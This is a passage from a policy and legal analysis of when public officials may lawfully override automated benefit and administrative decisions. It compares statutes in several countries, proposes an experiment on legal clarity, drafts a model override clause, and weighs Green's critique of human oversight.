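| Explanation | Evidence from experiments | Evidence from interviews and observation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool | Advice shifts assessments, but people follow it selectively and sometimes ignore it | Staff at the Allegheny hotline distrusted their tool and overrode it |
| Workload | None of these experiments varied it | Saxena and Guha observed repair work under time pressure |
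| Fear of blame | The Swiss results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not vary supervision | Professionals said they would not challenge their employer's guidelines |
| Uncertain authority | None of these experiments varied it | Some staff wanted guidance on when to override, but did not mention legal doubt |

Of the claims in the table, the one with the strongest experimental support is that advice influences officials, and the experiments included serving staff in several countries. They do not support the claim that officials accept whatever software produces. The explanation that officials defer because they fear blame has indirect experimental support and fits what staff say about their employers. The evidence that workload leads officials to defer comes from observation and testimony, but the explanation is plausible enough that an agency would be unwise to wait for a trial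 before reducing caseloads.

The empty cells partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study. *How Context Matters* points out that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and had not systematically investigated the circumstances in which caseworkers oversee a tool. Legal authority is one of those circumstances, so it may matter despite the lack of evidence that it does.

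### Why ordinary experiments cannot detect legal doubt

An experimenter who asks "Which applicant do you choose?" gives the participant permission to choose. This is a sensible way to study trust, but it removes the doubt that officials might have at work about their authority to decide. The experiment therefore cannot show whether that doubt stops officials from correcting errors they have noticed.

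Some researchers include authority in their definitions, as the EDPS does when it defines an operator. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) includes authority in its definition of human intervention. The paper examines how fair a decision seems to the person affected, depending on who makes it.

A study registered in 2026 comes closer. In *Value alignment in the public sector*, Choi, Jo and Schnell (2026) planned an online experiment with 1,800 participants on how front-line officials make decisions. The design combines three management styles, including bureaucratic and participatory, with four ways of presenting an AI system's values. Participants then report how they would act and how far they would rely on the AI. The results may show whether a rule-bound manager makes officials more deferential, but that is a separate question from the effect of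 unclear legal authority, because an official can know what her manager prefers and still be unsure what the law allows.

None of the experiments above tests the effect of legal clarity, though one may exist in a field such as tax or policing. They still help to limit the claim about unclear law. If participants defer even though they know the choice is theirs, something other than legal doubt must be responsible. That seems to be true of the Danish caseworkers, whose assessments shifted without any change in their authority. The recruiters and bankers were willing to ignore software, but this is little evidence of how they would act if overriding it might be unlawful.

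### A design that would isolate legal clarity

Suppose researchers recruit benefits officers and ask each to decide the same 24 invented claims for a rent supplement under an invented statute. Everyone sees the same payslips and software results. In six claims, the software has misapplied the regulations, for example by counting back pay as ordinary earnings. The only difference between the officers' materials is a short extract from the law, which the researchers assign at random.

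| Version | What the extract provides |
|---|---|
| Silent | The software calculates whether a claimant qualifies. The extract does not mention changing the result |
| Vague | Officers should normally follow the result, unless this would be inappropriate |
| Permissive | An officer may replace a result that does not follow the regulations |
| Prohibitive | An officer may not replace a result, even if it appears to be wrong |

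The extracts should be about the same length and come from the same source, because officials might otherwise respond to a statute's rank or a manager's tone. Before the experiment, lawyers who have not seen the claims should read each version. If they all agree that the vague extract permits an override, it is too clear to test the effect of doubt. Afterwards, the officials should say whether they thought they could lawfully replace a result, with "not sure" as an option.

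For each claim, an officer could accept the result, replace it, correct an entry or refer the claim to a colleague. She would also record whether the result looked wrong, even if she accepted it.

The main measure should be the share of all wrong results that officers replace, including errors they didn't notice, because the extract may affect how many they notice. An officer who thinks she cannot change anything has little reason to examine the payslips. If the prohibitive version makes officers notice fewer errors, counting only noticed errors would hide that finding.

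If legal doubt deters officials, officers given the permissive extract should replace more wrong results than those given the silent or vague one. If officers mainly fail to replace wrong results because they miss the errors, all three groups should replace about the same number. The prohibitive extract lets researchers distinguish the effect of doubt from that of a clear ban. If officers respond to silence as they do to a ban, they are reading silence as "no". Researchers should also check how many officers with the prohibitive extract enter false earnings to get the right answer.

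Permission might work by removing doubt about whether an override is lawful, or only by giving officers something to cite if anyone blames them. The researchers could test this by telling half the officers in each group that a supervisor will review their overrides by name, and promising the rest anonymity. If permission increases overrides only among officers who expect a review, they are probably using it to protect themselves from blame. If it has the same effect on both halves, the officers were more likely worried about acting unlawfully.

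The basic experiment would be affordable because it would need only about 480 officers, 120 for each extract. That sample would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level if officers replaced 20% of wrong results under the silent extract and 30% under the permissive one. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.3 between decisions by the same officer. Detecting that permission has this ten-point effect under review but none under anonymity would take about four times as many officers, roughly 1,900. Choi and colleagues planned for nearly that number.

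Choosing the proportion of wrong results is harder. An officer who finds the software wrong in a quarter of claims will soon stop trusting it. At a more realistic error rate of 8%, she would have to decide 75 claims to see six wrong results, and she might get bored and click through them. Using the same mix of claims in every group keeps the comparison between extracts fair, but the override rates would not predict those in a real office.

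*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues more broadly that most experiments treat a judge's tendency to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait, although the experimenter's choices can change it. The paper also describes a way to handle participants who influence one another. Researchers first vary the share of people treated in each group, then randomly choose who within the group receives the treatment. Benefits officers who share an office might compare their extracts, and one with the silent version could learn that her colleague is allowed to override. Giving some offices a single version and others a mixture would show how much such conversations matter, but would require more offices.

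The experiment needs an invented statute because an agency could not honestly tell some staff that they lack a power they have. But officers have less to fear in the experiment than at work, since nobody can sue over an invented rent supplement or fire them for exceeding an invented power. If permission still increased overrides, legal doubt would probably matter at least as much in a real office. If permission made no difference, doubt might have little effect, or officers might have had nothing to fear from breaking an invented law.

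## Laws that state when an official may override, and whether they are enough

Some legislatures have already written the kind of rules that an experiment on legal clarity would have to invent, but few of these rules give officials a general power to replace a computer's result. Germany and Finland limit the decisions that software may make alone, and Canada reserves the most serious decisions for humans. Austria's new law lets the person affected cancel an automated decision and get a new one from an official. Some Australian statutes expressly allow officials to replace a computer's decision, but the best-known of these powers has a condition that may exclude ordinary design mistakes.

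### What German software may decide alone

In 2017 Germany began allowing federal authorities to issue decisions without any human involvement. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act sets two conditions (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Another legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a "Beurteilungsspielraum", which is leeway to assess a case without full review by the courts. Few decisions have qualified so far, among them vehicle registrations and notices for the broadcasting fee (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, *Germany*, 2026).

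These conditions avoid most of the fettering problem, because in such cases the law gives officials no choice that a program could take away. But some decisions have only one lawful answer and still need judgement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of "prevailing public interest", a phrase that a court can review in full but an algorithm can hardly apply. Some scholars think section 35a should exclude such decisions too, but its legislative history does not support this view. The "exceptional payments" in the regulations that Petra applies raise the same difficulty.

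Parliament added a safeguard to section 24 at the same time. An authority that uses automated means must consider facts the person supplies if they matter to the case and the automated process would miss them. If the porter wrote to explain his back pay, a German authority could not ignore the letter just because its form had no field for the explanation. This is an input correction, because the official considers a new fact but applies the same rules. If the regulations counted all earnings, the letter would not change the result. Section 24 also places the duty on the authority, so Petra would still need a delegation to decide the claim herself.

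A German benefits claim would usually come under a separate social code with a looser test, which lets software decide unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. According to Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, the administration itself chooses whether to automate fully under this code and the tax code. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 is looser still. It does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation, but authorities must regularly check their algorithms and offer advice and hearings in person. A claimant there can reach a human more easily, but the right to a hearing does not determine what that person may change.

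If an authority automates a decision without the legal basis that section 35a requires, the decision is unlawful but usually not void. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer add that a court might disregard the breach, because scholars treat the section as a rule of procedure. If the decision required discretion, the defect is more serious and the decision may be void. The authority cannot cure the breach by having an official approve the result afterwards. It would have to start new proceedings and issue a new decision.

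Neither section seems likely to change soon. The amendments to the Act listed in Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a committee report from May, mostly concern electronic communication and change neither section.

### The free-text field on the tax return

German tax law gives people a simple way to avoid a fully automated decision. Tax offices may assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. A risk management system picks out unusual returns using confidential criteria, and staff check others at random. Taxpayers can also have a person check their return by writing in a designated field, according to *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, a note from Steuerberaterkammer Köln, Cologne's professional body for tax advisers.

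Suppose a nurse wants to deduct the cost of a course that fits none of the form's categories. She explains this in the form's text field, and an official considers it before the tax office makes any decision. She does not have to prove that the software would have got it wrong. The official applies tax law as they would to a paper return, and does not need a power to override because there is no result to replace.

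The free-text field works best for people who know their case is unusual. The porter would have had no reason to use one, since he did not know that the software would average his back pay. The general procedure act and the social code do not specify how people should ask for a human to consider facts the software would miss. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think this is justifiable, because procedures outside tax vary too much for one strict rule. But a benefits agency could add a free-text field to its form without a new statute, though it would need someone to read the entries.

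### Finland's advance sorting and Canada's impact levels

Since Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, an authority may automate a decision only if the matter needs no case-by-case discretion, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The second option lets an authority divide a single claim between a person and a program. Petra would decide whether the back pay was exceptional, and the software would then calculate the supplement from her answer. Because she would make her judgement before the software produced a result, she would have nothing to override.

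But the authority has to work out in advance which matters need judgement, and it can get this wrong. If it assumed that payroll data never needed interpreting, the porter's claim would go straight through the automated process. The Finnish rule would give him a good argument that the authority had automated too much, but it does not expressly state what an officer who notices the mistake may do. A report for the Nordic Council of Ministers does, however, describe Finland as far advanced in dealing with liability for automated decisions.

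Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the 2021 wording. Under that wording, decisions with a high or very high impact needed specific points for human intervention, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The software could only support those decisions.

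This makes it clear who decides, but only once a department has chosen the impact level. That choice depends partly on how long the decision's effects last and how easily the department can reverse them. A refused rent supplement may look reversible because the agency can pay arrears later, but if the porter has been evicted, arrears will not get his flat back. The directive is also an instruction to departments, not an Act of Parliament, so if a statute fixes the criteria for a benefit, the human who makes the final decision must still apply them.

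### Austria's objection without reasons

Austria's general procedure act required a human to approve each decision, according to explanatory notes from the Bundeskanzleramt, the federal chancellery. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the lower house of parliament voted on 23 September 2026 to allow fully automated decisions. Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, a newspaper report on the vote, described the upper house's approval as a formality.

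The government will specify by regulation which matters are suitable. It has in mind large numbers of similar decisions, such as grant applications, and has ruled out individual building permits. APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026) reports that authorities must run test phases, keep checking whether the decisions are lawful, and be able to intervene at any time. A system with a locked "change result" field would seem to breach that last requirement, unless someone else at the authority could unlock it.

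Anyone who receives an automated decision can object within two weeks and need not give reasons. The objection cancels the decision retroactively. According to APA-OTS's *Verfassungsausschuss beschließt umfassende Verwaltungsreform* (2026), a staff member then makes a new decision before the case can go to court.

This would solve the problem of authority. Once the porter objected, no automated decision would remain, and Petra would have the same power as in any other claim. She would not have to certify that the program had failed or explain why she disagreed with it. The Austrian method resembles the right to a new decision in Britain's former section 14, except that the objection itself removes the old decision.

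The rule relies on people objecting in time, though, and objecting could be risky. If the software had awarded the porter €200 when he was entitled to €300, his objection would apparently cancel the €200 award. He might then have no money while he waited for a new decision, and the new award could be lower. Under a safer rule, he would keep receiving the original award until the official decided.

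Under the Austrian law, officials may also face more blame than the software. Heute reports that automated decisions will not carry the name of a responsible person, and that the Green politician Süleyman Zorba criticised the law for not settling who is responsible for errors. If an official's replacement decision does carry her name, she becomes the first identifiable person to blame. Heute also reports that the law covers cases involving discretion, which Germany's general rule excludes. A ministry representative told the committee that AI would not weigh evidence, but many discretionary decisions require someone to weigh facts.

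### "Not functioning correctly"

Where an Australian statute treats a computer's output as an agency's decision, a replacement clause can let someone substitute another. Section 495B of the Migration Act does this only for the applicant's benefit and only if the program was "not functioning correctly". The phrase clearly covers a breakdown. It is much less clear whether it covers a program that runs exactly as its designers intended but gives a result the law does not allow. Section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act, which covers medicines and medical devices, uses a different test. The head of the health department may substitute a decision if satisfied that the computer's decision is incorrect. Applied to invented errors in Petra's office, the two tests would give different answers:

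| What went wrong | Was the program "not functioning correctly"? | Was the decision incorrect? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault makes the program read wages of €1,500 as €15,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A programmer enters the income limit as €1,060 instead of €1,600 | Probably | Yes |
| The designers leave out the exclusion for exceptional payments | Arguable | Yes |
| The program follows the regulations, but the result causes hardship | No | No, unless the law leaves a choice |

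The porter's case is in the third row. His lawyer could argue that the program's function is to apply the law, so a program that fails to apply part of the regulations is not functioning correctly. The agency could answer that the words refer to the program rather than the decision, and that a technician would find that the program meets its specification. It could add that Parliament has used the broader test elsewhere, so it evidently knew how to write it. The dispute matters because a program can work as planned and still produce unlawful debts, as Robodebt's averaging calculation did.

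The agency would also have a practical reason to prefer the narrow reading, because if it certifies that the program was not functioning correctly in the porter's case, everyone else whose back pay the program averaged can ask about their own. A ground for override based on the individual decision lets an official correct one claim without first finding the whole system at fault. The agency should still look for the other claims, but the porter would not have to wait while it counted them.

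Neither test covers the fourth row, but the aged care bill that the Senate passed in July would, because it relies on the assessor's clinical judgement. Whether to let officials depart from a correct result is a question of policy as well as error, and Parliament has to decide it openly.

The phrase "evaluative determinations", in Australia's 2026 disability insurance bill, raises the related problem of where calculation ends and judgement begins. Adding up the hours in a support plan is a calculation, but deciding whether someone needs help at night is an evaluation. Deciding whether back pay is exceptional is also an evaluation, though a smaller one. If a statute applies different rules to evaluations, an official must recognise an evaluation to know what she may do. Drafters could help by listing each provision that requires one.

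The federal government is also developing a general framework for automated decisions, as the Robodebt royal commission recommended. The framework could give officials a standard power to replace a computer's output when a statute treats that output as a decision but provides no way to change it. A standard power would be easier to teach to staff than a different test in every Act, though it would need exceptions for schemes where Parliament wants the result to be final.

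### Testing a clause for Petra

A clause that gave Petra a usable power would have to specify who may override, on what grounds and in which direction, and what reasons they must give. It would also have to cover protection from blame and whether the software must allow the change. Suppose Parliament adds this sentence to the Act on rent supplements: "An officer may replace a housing benefit decision made by a computer if the decision is wrong, and must record why."

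| Point | What the clause settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "An officer" | Whether Petra qualifies or only team leaders do |
| Grounds | The decision must be "wrong" | Whether a lawful but harsh result is wrong |
| Direction | No limit | Whether claimants can respond before an officer cuts an award |
| Reasons | The officer must record them | How much detail is enough |
| Blame | Nothing | Whether a manager may discipline her for overriding |
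| Software | Nothing | Whether the agency must unlock the field |

The sentence is still a great improvement for the porter. It overrides the manual's instruction to accept every result, because the Act outranks the manual. But a cautious manager could read "officer" as team leader and "wrong" as a technical fault, and leave Petra where she was. A longer version could close most of the gaps:

1. Any officer authorised to decide claims may replace a computer's decision that does not follow this Act or the regulations.
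2. Before reducing an award, the officer must give the claimant an opportunity to respond.
3. The officer must record the fact or rule that the computer got wrong and the evidence for it.
4. The agency must not penalise an officer for replacing a decision, or for leaving one in place, if she acted honestly and with reasonable care.
5. The agency must ensure that its software allows officers to use this power.

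Petra could now grant the porter's supplement. She would record that the program had counted an exceptional payment and attach the payslip. She still could not pay him more than the formula allows. If the program had overpaid his neighbour, she could reduce the award, but only after hearing from the neighbour. Some legislatures would allow changes only in the claimant's favour, as section 495B does. The agency would then need another power to stop an overpayment.

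Drafters also have to decide how broad the grounds for override should be. Parliament could let officers depart from the regulations in cases of severe hardship, but it would need to define hardship and decide who pays for the exceptions. A vague ground would leave officers uncertain again. In South Africa, the High Court objected to letting officials choose between conflicting checks without criteria.

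The fourth paragraph protects officials from blame for accepting a result as well as for replacing it, because once they have the power to override, they could be blamed for not using it. Before the clause, Petra could say that the manual left her no choice. Afterwards, an inquiry could ask why she had not overridden the result, even if she had 60 files to finish that day. The paragraph could not prevent subtler penalties, such as a poor appraisal or a less interesting job. To prevent these, managers would have to change how they measured her work, for example by no longer counting a careful override as a slow decision.

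Finally, the fifth paragraph depends on someone enforcing it. If the field stayed locked, Petra would have the authority to override but no way to do it in the software, the reverse of the Australian aged care assessors' position. A sensible clause might let her issue the decision by letter until the agency fixed the software.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green thinks governments that focus on giving officials power to override automated decisions are solving the wrong problem. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". In his view, all three approaches assume that people can oversee algorithms well, but most of the evidence suggests they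 cannot.

People find it hard to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they often make the wrong choice about which to follow. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

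The usual remedies also fall short. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green regards part of the problem as built into the task, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

Second, Green objects that these policies make bad tools look acceptable. In a 2016 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, partly because they had discretion to disregard it. Green replies that if the court doubted the score's accuracy or fairness, it should have kept the score away from judges until someone improved it. An algorithm cannot improve sentences unless it changes some of them, yet the court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the score had made no difference to it.

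Human oversight also shifts blame to frontline staff. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green argues that staff should still bear some responsibility, depending on whether the agency should have been using the tool and whether anyone could reasonably have overseen it.

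He proposes "institutional oversight", which would make the agency justify the tool before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the tool becomes, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software could do most of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy. People should decide alone if the decision needs much discretion and the tool is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the tool helps them.

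If the agency wanted people and software to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would use it. It would publish the results and a plan for monitoring. The public or an elected body would have to approve the tool before the agency could use it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, under which departments submit reports to the city council and wait for its decision.

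### Whether officials still need the power

Defenders of a clear override power can accept much of this and still argue that the power is necessary, though not sufficient, because training, time and good evidence are useless to an official who is not allowed to override the decision. Both positions need some adjustment.

Green's evidence is strongest for tools that predict behaviour. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but Petra can look at a payslip and see that eight months of pay arrived at once. Checking a document against a stated rule is easier than judging a prediction, and her reasons are easier for someone else to check. The evidence on predictions is also more mixed than it was in 2022, because child protection workers have made better use of an algorithm than his argument would suggest. His findings are therefore a weaker reason to deny Petra the power to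 override than to deny it to someone reviewing risk scores on instinct.

Even in her office, the value of overrides depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose officers correct half of its errors but wrongly replace 2% of its correct results. If the software gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, they fix 50 and introduce 18 new errors, so the total falls from 100 to 68. If it gets only 20 wrong, they fix 10 and introduce about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 30. Overrides are therefore most useful when the software is inaccurate, which is also when an agency has the least excuse for using it. This supports Green's demand that the agency justify the tool first.

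Requiring officers to identify which rule was broken and the evidence of the breach could change this outcome. Suppose they then wrongly replaced only 0.5% of correct results. With the better software, they would introduce about five errors. If they still fixed ten, total errors would fall from 20 to 15.

His warning about legitimacy applies in Britain. An agency there could cite a well-drafted override clause as evidence of meaningful human involvement, and so avoid the safeguards for solely automated decisions. Parliament could prevent this by keeping the right to a fresh human decision wherever software produced the first result.

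A clear power to override is also not always necessary. Petra may not need a new power if she already holds a delegation and the software only makes recommendations. Some American immigration officers ignored their tool even though the rules were unclear. But where a statute makes the software's result binding, as the Ombudsman found in aged care, officials need a legal power to override it, because training and courage cannot make an override lawful. That power is not sufficient, however. Poland's advisers had it, but their managers discouraged them from using it.

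Institutional oversight could not replace the power to override either. A tool with a 1% error rate might pass any reasonable test, but at 100,000 claims a year it would still produce 1,000 wrong results that someone has to be able to correct. The law may also change after a tool is approved. An elected body could have approved Australia's automatic payment cancellations while the statute required them, and the same software would have become unlawful when the statute's "must" changed to "may". Green does call for continued monitoring, which would have had to cover changes in the law as well as the accuracy of the code.

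Agencies may also justify their tools badly. Australia's health department, for example, defended the aged care algorithm by citing its trial assessments. A public review would have helped only if the reviewers had seen the consultants' report on that trial and understood what it left out.

The two approaches work better together. If Petra had to record each override and send it to the team that maintained the program, the team would see from a second and third case of back pay a fault that it could not see from one file. The agency could then correct the code and reopen the earlier refusals, including those of people who never complained. Otherwise, she and her colleagues could keep correcting the same mistake for years, one claimant at a time, while the agency cited their overrides as proof that its safeguards worked.
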